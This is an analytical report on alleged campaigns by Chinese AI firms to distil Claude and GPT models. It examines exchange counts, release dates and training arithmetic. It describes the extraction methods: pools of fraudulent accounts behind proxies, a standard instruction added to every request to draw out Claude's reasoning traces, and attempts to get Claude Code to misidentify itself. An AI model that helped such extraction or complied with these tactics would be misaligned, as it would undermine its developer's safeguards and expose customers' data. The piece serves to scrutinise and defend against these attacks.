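The process reward penalises faults such as badly formed tool calls and mixing languages. The speed reward favours finishing sooner, and α and β set how much each reward counts. Training then weights each action by the rewards from that step onwards, minus a baseline.

Suppose the student fixes the shipping bug in six steps and earns 1 point at the end, but loses 0.1 for a badly formed command at step 2. If we ignore speed and take a baseline of 0.5, steps 1 and 2 get a weight of 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = +0.4, while steps 3 to 6 get +0.5. If the repair had failed, the weights would have been −0.6 and −0.5. Either way, the bad command lowers the first two weights by 0.1, much less than the 1 point lost by failing the task. Step 1 is penalised even though the mistake came at step 2, and such errors average out only over many attempts.

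Reinforcement learning teaches little if the student never succeeds, so developers usually fine-tune on recordings first. In the comparison of real and stitched recordings, a student with 4 billion weights trained on real ones solved an average of 30% of the 2025 AIME problems per attempt, and 73% of them at least once in 32 attempts. The problems it solves only occasionally are good material for reinforcement learning.

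A developer can follow this whole recipe with an open teacher model, so using it is not in itself evidence that a firm copied Claude. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) started from 64,274 trajectories generated by one of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with correct final answers, and then used reinforcement learning on about 37,000 problems.

### Which MiniMax models could have benefited

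The agencies say MiniMax distilled American models in "late 2025" to improve M2. MiniMax released the original M2 in late October 2025 and followed it with several updates.

| MiniMax model | Release | Selected American models released shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | Late October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Haiku 4.5 (15 October) |
| M2.1 | Late December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
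| M2.5 | Mid-February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) |
| M2.7 | Mid-March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on the agencies' list, had been available for months when M2 came out. Gemini 3 Pro was not yet available, so it cannot have been used to train the original M2, though it could have been used for M2.1 or later versions. The list also includes "Gemini 1", which is puzzling because Google's first Gemini models dated from December 2023 and would have been a poor source of training data for coding by late 2025.

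The dates also hint at which model Anthropic saw MiniMax training. If it was the original M2, the new Claude model was probably Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, but the agencies list neither for MiniMax. They do list "Claude Opus" without a version number. If that means Opus 4.5, the best fit is M2.1, which came out a month later. If it means Opus 4.6, the best fit is M2.5, but the switch would then fall outside "late 2025". Anthropic could settle this by naming the two models.

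### What MiniMax has published

MiniMax openly describes using distillation for part of the M2 series. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* mentions trajectories from "a rotating set of strong teacher models" for web research, office work and slides. It doesn't name the teachers, which could have been American models, open Chinese models or MiniMax's own.

The report makes no such statement about coding, the main subject of Anthropic's accusation. It describes the tasks and tests in detail but doesn't make clear which model wrote the first solutions. MiniMax seems to have used its own models for some of the work on building new applications. Its experts wrote instructions to correct those models' bad habits, such as overusing gradient backgrounds on web pages. MiniMax then removed some of the instructions from the training examples so that the student would learn to follow them without being told.

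From M2 to M2.7, scores rose by 33.8 points on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and by 27.5 on Toolathlon, a test of using many different tools. MiniMax attributes its largest gains to new kinds of training tasks. Scores rose more slowly on two software repair benchmarks where M2 was already strong. This pattern is compatible with Claude's recordings having helped the original M2 to code, but also with MiniMax having built a good set of coding tasks early on. Repeating M2's reinforcement learning from a starting model that had seen no American recordings would help distinguish these explanations, but MiniMax has not published such a test.

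Some of MiniMax's requests to Claude may have been for benchmarking. The report compares M2.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and averages several coding scores over four trials. Running a 500-task benchmark four times, with 50 replies per task, would produce 100,000 exchanges that look much like trajectory collection. But it would take 130 evaluations of that size to reach 13 million exchanges, so benchmarking is unlikely to explain most of the traffic.

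The agencies also allege that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick it into identifying itself as a MiniMax product. MiniMax's customer guide, *Claude Code*, explains how to run the firm's own models in the program, so using Claude Code does not always mean using Claude.

None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. MiniMax's technical report, published in May, does not address them.

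## Moonshot AI: agent data and the alleged use of customers' conversations

To record Claude at work, a developer needs realistic tasks to give it. MiniMax says it built many of its tasks from public code. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, also used requests from its own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed these requests to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

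The US agencies allege a wider campaign that has targeted American models, 18 by CyberScoop's count, since at least mid-2025. SecureWorld reports that the agencies link GPT-4o to Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3.

### The two counts

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of various types to conduct over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The requests targeted agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer vision, and computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Later in the campaign, Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

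These subjects fit Kimi K2.5, a model that neither Anthropic nor the agencies name. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published the same month, describes the model as a version of K2 with further pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. Moonshot says the model is especially good at turning images and video into working code. But most leading developers were working on vision and agents at the time, so the match is only weak evidence that Claude's answers were used to train K2.5.

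In September, Anthropic reported over 23 million exchanges from May to July 2026, or about 250,000 a day. The total is nearly seven times the February figure, though Anthropic did not say what period the February figure covered.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, well before K2 in July 2025, so the release dates are consistent with a link between them. But GPT-4o was a weak teacher for coding and agent work, which are K2's specialities. It could have helped more with ordinary conversation and writing.

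### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

GTG-16002 is Anthropic's name for the case involving Moonshot's customers. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, the vast majority to Opus models. The requests came through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which is light use for a programmer.

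At that rate, relaying would have produced about 2.8 million exchanges in three months, or 12% of the 23 million. Anthropic does not say how long the relaying lasted or whether those ten days were typical. It says Moonshot also obtained reasoning traces by other means, so customers' conversations were probably only part of the campaign.

林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that relaying a request and distilling the answer are separate acts. A relayed answer comes from Claude and does not improve Kimi unless Moonshot later trains on it. But it can make Kimi look better than it is, because customers who like the answer will credit Kimi. Relayed answers could also inflate Kimi's results in tests run through Moonshot's own service, but not in tests of downloaded Kimi weights run on the tester's own computers.

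Anthropic does not explain how it knows what Moonshot's customers saw on their screens, but follow-up messages could have shown it. Each request to a language model normally includes the conversation so far, so Anthropic could have read replies such as "that fixed the login page, but now the menu is gone," which a customer would write only after receiving the previous answer. Anthropic could also have seen attempts to extract Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges, because those attempts went through Claude. It would have been harder to see which exchanges Moonshot eventually used in training.

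Moonshot's motive is also unclear. It may have wanted the training data, better answers for some customers, or relief from a shortage of chips. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing power. Anthropic does not date the ten-day period, so it may have come before or after the pause.

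### Why real requests are useful

A developer wants its model to do well on the requests that customers actually send. If d(s) is the share of customers' requests that are of kind s, the quantity to reduce is

failure rate in use = Σ d(s) × failure rate on s, summed over every kind of request s.

Training on invented prompts gives each kind of request a different weight. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training examples, and the student model's failure rate on each kind of request is 10/√n, where n is the number of examples of that kind. The numbers below are invented.

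| Kind of request | Share of invented prompts | Share of customers' requests | Failure rate, trained on invented prompts | Failure rate, trained on customers' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained exercise | 80% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Vague request | 15% | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| Repair to a large, untidy program | 5% | 50% | 45% | 14% |

With real customers, the student model trained on invented prompts fails 32% of the time and the other student fails 17%. On a test made of invented prompts, their failure rates are 15% and 21% respectively, so a developer that relied on that test would pick the model that fails more often with real customers.

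Real conversations also contain details that are hard to invent. A programmer may paste in an error message from a system that three companies built over ten years, leave out the important file, and change the goal halfway through. The programmer's next message often shows whether the answer worked, which gives the AI developer a rough grade without a separate evaluation. Because the requests come from many people with different problems, they lack the repetition that helped Anthropic recognise earlier campaigns.

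But customers also ask a lot of easy questions, and a strong student model learns little from those. In the *s1* experiment, a thousand carefully chosen questions worked much better than a random thousand from the same pool. Customers' requests also rarely come with a known answer or a set of tests, so the developer needs another way to filter out Claude's mistakes. A developer would probably do best to select the difficult requests and mix them with tasks it can check automatically.

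### DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also gave its customers Claude's answers without telling them. It says DeepSeek identified people using its models through coding programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. These customers would have supplied long programming sessions useful for training agents.

Xiaomi, an electronics maker that the agencies did not accuse, allegedly used a different method. It answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later put them through Claude, sending more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. This would have given it both MiMo's and Claude's answers to the same requests. A developer can fine-tune a model on Claude's answers, or use the pairs to train a reward model that prefers answers like Claude's. Anthropic says Xiaomi wanted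 data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and also had Claude reconstruct customers' programming environments from the transcripts. Such a reconstruction could turn a single conversation into a task that a student model can practise repeatedly.

Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect conversations from developers abroad. Its evidence is that most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but companies often offer free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi might have decided only later to use the data.

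MiniMax allegedly collected conversations from people who knew they were using American models. According to Anthropic, it set up a proxy reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. But a reseller has an ordinary commercial reason to sell only models that people in China cannot buy directly. The hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models, though neither shows what MiniMax did with the conversations.

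### What the conversations contained

Some customers' requests included information they would not have wanted to send to an American company. Anthropic describes a Moonshot user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance records of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies.

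DeepSeek's relayed requests allegedly exposed a Chinese technology company's plans for a flagship AI programme, credentials for a Russian government database, and work on a police system that compared people's movements with police records. The Xiaomi requests contained names, contact details, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many users had reached MiMo through services popular in the United States and Europe, but Anthropic found no indication that the exposed data belonged to Americans.

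Anthropic could describe these cases because it received the conversations. The resellers in between may also have kept copies, since some sell logs of their customers' requests. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was sending their requests to another company. It considers the three firms' conduct probably inconsistent with privacy laws and their own terms of service.

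Training on such conversations could also expose customers' secrets. The student model normally learns to write only Claude's replies, with the customer's messages as context, but those replies often repeat parts of the customer's code. A password in a saved reply could end up in the student's weights, and Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic does not report finding any such leak, and a careful developer would remove passwords before training.

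### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) dates K3's release to 16 July. That was 37 days after Fable 5's launch, and for about half of that time nobody could buy access to Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
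| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 through its apps and API |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights |

The suspension followed a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, received a normal reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time on 12 June and an error about a minute later.

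Moonshot therefore had a little over three days in June and about 15 in July to collect answers from Fable 5 before K3's release. At its average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have collected about 750,000 in June alone, close to the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, and about 4.5 million over all 18 days. These are upper estimates, because they assume Moonshot sent all its requests to Fable 5.

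Training on the answers would not have taken long. The *s1* experiment used about 7 GPU hours to fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 examples. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, so 100,000 examples of the same length would take roughly 2,300 GPU hours, or a little over two hours on 1,000 GPUs. Longer agent recordings and the difficulty of running such a large model could raise that to a day or more. Moonshot could still have finished in time, even if it collected most of the answers in July.

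The agencies' claim about Fable 5 is therefore possible, but Anthropic's report gives it little support. Anthropic introduces the campaigns in the report as targeting its Opus-class models, and names only Opus in the Moonshot case. Because Anthropic runs Fable 5, it would have records of any requests to the model, but it might have left them out of the report, which it says covers only a small sample of the techniques it found.

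Opus was also available for longer than Fable 5. If Moonshot made its exchanges at a steady rate, about 19 million of the 23 million came before K3's release, and only those made while Fable 5 was on sale could have used that model. So if Claude contributed substantially to K3, Opus models were probably the main teachers.

Some requests to Fable 5 would have produced Opus answers anyway, because Anthropic passes a request to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's safety filters block it. Moonshot reports in a footnote to its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that Fable 5 fell back on another model in 35% of the tasks in one coding benchmark. The footnote also shows that somebody ran Fable 5 on coding tasks for Moonshot's comparison before K3 came out. Moonshot says that a third party did the testing for at least one comparison. Benchmarking could therefore explain some requests to Fable 5, though anyone who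 saved the answers could also have trained on them.

### Kratsios's accusation

Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had signed the April memorandum on distillation, accused Moonshot in a post on X on Wednesday 22 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) and Quartz (2026). Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, covered it within hours, early on 23 July in Hong Kong. CyberScoop dates the accusation to June, but K3 had not come out then.

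Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 while developing K3. He alleged that the firm had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If both allegations are true, the servers would have helped most with K3's pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, while Fable 5's answers came too late to affect much more than the final stages.

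The agencies repeated the allegation about Fable 5 seven weeks later. They may have relied on the same information as Kratsios, in which case repeating the allegation does not confirm it. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious about his company's models, telling Bloomberg in July that it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By September, the agencies listed several GPT models among Moonshot's targets.

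### Moonshot's account of its training

Moonshot's technical reports describe ways to produce agent data without taking requests from customers. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes K2's later training as relying on a large-scale system for generating synthetic agent data, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), the system writes descriptions of tools, creates agents and tasks that use those tools, and simulates the resulting trajectories.

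For example, the system might describe a tool for searching train times and another for buying tickets, then invent a traveller who needs to reach Shanghai before noon for less than 600 yuan. A model playing the agent searches for a train, and a simulator replies with a made-up timetable. Developers can produce huge numbers of such tasks cheaply. But simulated travellers make only the requests the system generates, and a simulated ticket office may accept a command that a real one would reject. Real customers' conversations would help fill these gaps.

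The system also needs a model to act as the agent. If that model were Claude or GPT-4o, the trajectories would be both synthetic and distilled. The accusation could therefore be true even if the data is synthetic as described, although the description shows that Moonshot had its own method for producing tasks.

Moonshot had also argued publicly that imitation has limits. *Kimi Researcher*, its account of its research agent, says that supervised fine-tuning struggles with long agent tasks in changing environments, partly because good training examples are hard to label. K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), accordingly emphasises reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks. genaiassembling reports that Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into K3. If some of those teachers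 had trained on Claude's answers, K3 could have learned from Claude indirectly.

K3's training and testing used 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run programs safely. If each held one attempt with 50 replies, Kimi models would have written about 2.6 billion replies, over a hundred times the number of exchanges Anthropic counted from May to July. A fairly small number of copied recordings could still have mattered early on, by making the student model good enough to learn from its own attempts.

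Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. It credits changes to the model's design, better training methods and better data. Distillation through an API could have contributed to the data but cannot explain the new design. In its launch post, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 overall and offered a noticeably worse user experience.

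林 writes that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours. China's Commerce Ministry had rejected the accusation over K3 in July, before Anthropic published its allegations about customers' conversations. CSET describes the ministry's statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the K3 accusation.

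## Alibaba, Z.AI and StepFun: reasoning and coding data in bulk

The largest campaign in Anthropic's reports involves Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. That is an average of up to about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds over 24 hours. Thousands of accounts working at that rate together suggest an automated system, although a single programmer with a busy coding agent might match it for a day.

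Anthropic had first accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June, which gave a much lower count. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

The two periods overlap by five weeks. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell within the overlap, the other 122 million would have come in the eight weeks after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the letter. So either Alibaba sharply increased its requests after Anthropic had identified the campaign, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic does not reconcile the figures or explain how it linked the accounts to Alibaba.

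In September, Anthropic said that Alibaba had used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic did not separate those requests perfectly, some of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba came from other firms.

### How Claude's reasoning allegedly became training data

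Anthropic says Alibaba wanted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The requests covered agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks and writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip.

Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request to get Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer, then saved the replies and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning. The conversion is mostly reformatting. A reasoning model outputs its reasoning and its answer separately, so a developer has to split each of Claude's replies the same way.

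This differs from the reasoning that DeepSeek allegedly had Claude reconstruct for finished answers. The text can include false starts and corrections if Claude works on the problem as it writes, but it may be only a tidy summary if Claude has already solved the problem in its hidden reasoning.

### What a student learns from a trace

SecureWorld says reasoning data is attractive because it teaches a student "methodology, not just facts". In multiplication, for example, a student trained only on answers, such as 47 × 86 = 4,042, could memorise the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers without learning to multiply. A reasoning trace might show that 47 × 80 = 3,760, 47 × 6 = 282, and 3,760 + 282 = 4,042. Each step breaks down into additions and products of single digits, and there are only 100 such products. The same steps recur in many problems, so the student gets a lot of practice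 at each one. It can then use them on the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, few of which it will have seen.

Training on traces also teaches the student to use more computation on a problem. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit into that amount. Writing down intermediate results spreads the calculation over many tokens, and the model can read earlier results as it continues. A student trained only on final answers learns to answer immediately, even when its teacher needed thousands of tokens to solve the problem.

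In programming, a trace can show when a solution applies. Suppose Claude speeds up a kernel by having it process 128 values at a time instead of 64. A student trained only on the finished code may learn to write 128 everywhere. The trace might also include the reason for the choice, which is that 64 values left half of the chip's fast memory empty and 256 would not fit. A student that learned this reasoning could work out that 64 is the right number for a chip with half as much fast memory.

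A trace also gives a student model more to learn than a final answer does. If the student gives equal probability to all 9,000 four-digit numbers and the teacher puts all its probability on one, the gap between them is ln 9,000, or about 9.1 nats. A gap of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 250 nats over a trace of 5,000 tokens. Some of that gap is a difference in phrasing, and copying Claude's phrasing does not make a student better at mathematics.

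The *s1* student improved greatly even though nearly half of its training examples ended in wrong answers, which suggests that the reasoning in an example matters more than the final answer. However, a student that has learned to write long traces is more expensive to run, because it uses many more tokens on each question.

### The agencies' account of Alibaba

The NSA, CISA and the FBI seem to describe a different campaign. They date it to late 2025, before Opus 4.6 and 4.7 existed, and name Claude 4 models and GPT-5. The abilities they list include software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and creating images and characters. SecureWorld describes this activity as narrower than that of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

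Hidden reasoning would be less useful for some of these purposes. A customer-service model has to write polite, accurate replies that follow company rules, and it can learn much of that from finished replies. A model can also learn much about inventing fictional characters from finished examples. "Image creation" is harder to interpret because Claude produces text and code rather than pictures. The agencies may mean descriptions written for an image generator.

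Oddly, the agencies do not mention the larger campaign. They describe activity by Z.AI up to mid-2026, so they were still collecting information after 2025, and the press had covered Anthropic's letter in June. The two accounts do not confirm each other, since they concern different periods and models. They overlap mainly in the interest in software engineering and agents, which SecureWorld also mentions.

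### Claude as a research assistant

Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude in its own AI research, to develop internal infrastructure for building models, create reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs. Alibaba's engineers would have used Claude's output as software or advice instead of training a student model to imitate it, so this is not distillation.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing Claude's output with something else that does the same job. If Claude wrote a program that distributes training data across 1,000 chips, an engineer could rewrite it from scratch, and as long as it delivered the same data, the resulting model would be essentially the same. But if the engineer replaced Claude's reasoning traces with another model's, the student model would learn to reason differently, even if every final answer stayed the same.

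Reinforcement learning environments are closer to the border of what counts as distillation. An environment contains a task, the tools for doing it and a check on the result. If Claude writes the software but fixed tests check the result, the student model learns from its own attempts and picks up little of Claude's style. The process is much more like distillation if Claude also judges the attempts, because the student then learns to produce whatever Claude scores highly.

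Research help can also stay useful for longer than copied traces. The traces mostly improve a model at the kinds of task the developer asked about, and they lose value when a better teacher model comes out. A faster kernel makes every later training run cheaper, and a good model design can improve models that are never trained on Claude's output. Claude's research help could therefore have been worth more to Alibaba than the traces, but Anthropic does not estimate how much it contributed.

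It also makes the count harder to interpret. Anthropic describes all 151 million exchanges as distillation attacks and does not say whether it left out the research requests. 1,000 engineers making 500 exchanges a day for 65 working days would produce over 32 million.

The research requests might explain how Anthropic knows what Alibaba did with the saved replies. An engineer who asks Claude to fix training code has to show it the code, which may include the names of the data and the model. Anthropic does not say whether it learned about the Qwen models this way.

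### Which Qwen models could have benefited

Anthropic says the traces helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.5 on 16 February. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026) dates an open Qwen3.6 model to April, and TechNode (2026) covered the launch of Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May.

| Qwen model | Release in 2026 | Opportunity to use the alleged traces |
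|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 February | Opus 4.6 had been out for 11 days, and Opus 4.7 was not yet available |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April | At most nine days of the campaign described in the June letter |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May | Four weeks of that campaign |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | All the exchanges from May to July |

The original Qwen3.5 barely passes the release-date test. Alibaba would have had only 11 days to collect Opus 4.6's answers and train on them, and would have done so months before either of Anthropic's counts begins. But Alibaba described that model as the first in a series, so Anthropic may mean a later one.

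Of the models Anthropic names, Qwen3.7-Max best fits the accusation. At the average rate in the June letter, Alibaba would have made about 18 million exchanges before the model's launch, over 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. The model's specialities also fit. TechNode reports that Alibaba promoted it for tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, and that in an internal test it used tools more than 1,000 times while rewriting a kernel, making the model run about ten times as fast. These specialities are only weak evidence of distillation, because any company working with new chips would want a model that writes good kernels.

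Most of the exchanges came too late to help train even Qwen3.7-Max. At the peak rate of 3 million a day, Alibaba could have made no more than 60 million in the first 20 days of May, which leaves over 90 million for the following ten weeks. If Alibaba trained on these later exchanges, it must have used them for updates or for a later model. Qwen3.8-Max is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic does not mention it. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba built that model from Qwen3.5 and has not disclosed its training data.

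The agencies' claim about late 2025 fits Qwen's release dates, but almost any dates would, because the agencies name only the "Qwen family" and new Qwen models come out every few months.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, AsiaOne reports, although it was publicly challenging its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies at the time. It did not respond to China's state-run Global Times either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that distillation is common throughout the industry, a claim China's Commerce Ministry later made too. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of distilling Claude, using conversations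 it had bought from data vendors.

### Z.AI: billions of tokens and millions of exchanges

The agencies allege that by the middle of 2026 Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had taken billions of tokens from two American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for distillation. SecureWorld says the purpose was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. Anthropic counted over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days of June and July.

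The two figures are compatible. 3.4 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total 3.4 billion tokens, and reasoning traces are often longer than 1,000 tokens. But the agencies' figure includes GPT-5.5, whose traffic Anthropic cannot see, and neither figure measures how much training data Z.AI ended up with.

Z.AI allegedly used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean data it already had. According to Anthropic, it sent reasoning traces extracted from Claude back to Claude to be cleaned for training GLM. Extracting a 5,000-token trace takes 5,000 tokens of output, and cleaning it takes another 5,000 of input and perhaps 5,000 more of output. The exchanges would then total 15,000 tokens but give Z.AI only one 5,000-token example to train on. Cleaning might even make the example worse if Claude removed the false starts that show how to recover from a mistake.

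Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted more than 3 million exchanges from Z.AI, including 770,609 that passed through the cleaning system. Anthropic says most of the 3 million were for cleaning, but 770,609 is only about a quarter. Z.AI may have had other cleaning steps, or Anthropic may be using "cleaning" loosely.

Accounts of the advisory do not name a GLM model that benefited, so the release-date test applies only to Anthropic's version. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June. Anthropic's 17 days reach into July, so if they were consecutive, they began no earlier than 15 June, and nearly all of the exchanges came too late for GLM-5.2.

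CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.AI had therefore come within about six months of these American models before most of the traffic Anthropic counted took place. It may have distilled American models earlier, but Anthropic has not published a count of any earlier distillation.

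GLM-5.3 is a better match. Anthropic says Z.AI ran a second campaign before its release to collect hacking skills. Z.AI's researchers allegedly turned public data about software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They allegedly had another American company's best model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic does not name the other company. My guess is that the model was GPT-5.5, because the agencies list it.

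Z.AI first tried to distill Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the model's safeguards made the attempts less effective, according to Anthropic. Only one distillation case in Anthropic's report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it appears to be Z.AI's rather than Moonshot's.

The agencies and Anthropic agree more closely about Z.AI than about Alibaba. Both say Z.AI tried to obtain Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning around the middle of 2026, though the agencies may have learned of this from Anthropic. Z.AI did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory.

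### StepFun and the missing Step 4

Of these three firms, Alibaba has the most public evidence against it and StepFun the least. Anthropic has published two counts for Alibaba, named the Claude models and described how their replies became training data, though all of this comes from one company. StepFun, which supplies models for phones and cars, appears in neither of Anthropic's reports.

The agencies allege that StepFun distilled American models in late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent functions of a model called Step 4. They name four Claude models and five GPT-5 series models, the newest being GPT-5.2 from December 2025. SecureWorld, The Next Web and *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) describe the advisory but give no count of StepFun's exchanges and cite no supporting records from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's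 silence does not clear StepFun, because Anthropic's September report covers campaigns it detected after February 2026, when much of the alleged period was already over.

The most specific public detail is that StepFun reportedly shared pools of accounts among its staff and used software to spread requests across them. Such a system would help a distillation campaign, but it would also help programmers who wanted to use Claude for everyday coding and could not buy it in China. Some requests may also have been for benchmarking. StepFun's paper *Step 3.5 Flash* compares the model of that name, released in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on eight benchmarks, and both American models are on the agencies' list.

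The release-date test does not work for Step 4, because StepFun does not seem to have released a model with that name. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) reported in June that the company had released only the Step 1 to Step 3 series. LLM Reference's *Step Models by StepFun* goes directly from Step 3.7 Flash to Step 5 Preview. StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) is dated 29 May, and *阶跃星辰发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (高, 2026) reported the preview's release on 20 September, 12 days after the advisory. The finished Step 5 followed on 1 December, according to ifanr's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026).

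Step 4 may have been an internal name for a model that StepFun abandoned or released under another name. StepFun may also have skipped the number, as some Chinese companies do because "four" sounds like "death". The accusation would be more credible if the agencies knew the internal name of an unreleased model, because they would probably have had a source with access to the company's plans, and less credible if they got the name wrong.

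The American models on the list were all available before Step 3.5 Flash came out, so StepFun could have used their answers for that model or any later one. The agencies do not accuse it of doing so. StepFun could clear up part of the confusion by explaining what Step 4 was, but it did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment. DoNews reported in June that the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, which gives it a good reason to be careful in public.

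## How much of the six firms' progress distillation could explain

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. If so, the firms' models would be far worse without answers from American models. If distillation is only a supplement, the models might have scored a few points lower or come out a few months later without it.

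### The campaigns in tokens, computing and money

Training depends on the number of tokens, but Anthropic counts exchanges and does not give their average length, so the table below gives ranges. The lower figures assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is about right for a question and a worked answer. The higher figures assume 20,000, which is plausible for agent work because each request includes the conversation so far.

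Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the weights:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek says it pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3,300 × 10²¹ operations. The table applies the formula to a student of the same size that trains on each token once. The costs are based on Claude Sonnet 4's list price of $15 per million output tokens.

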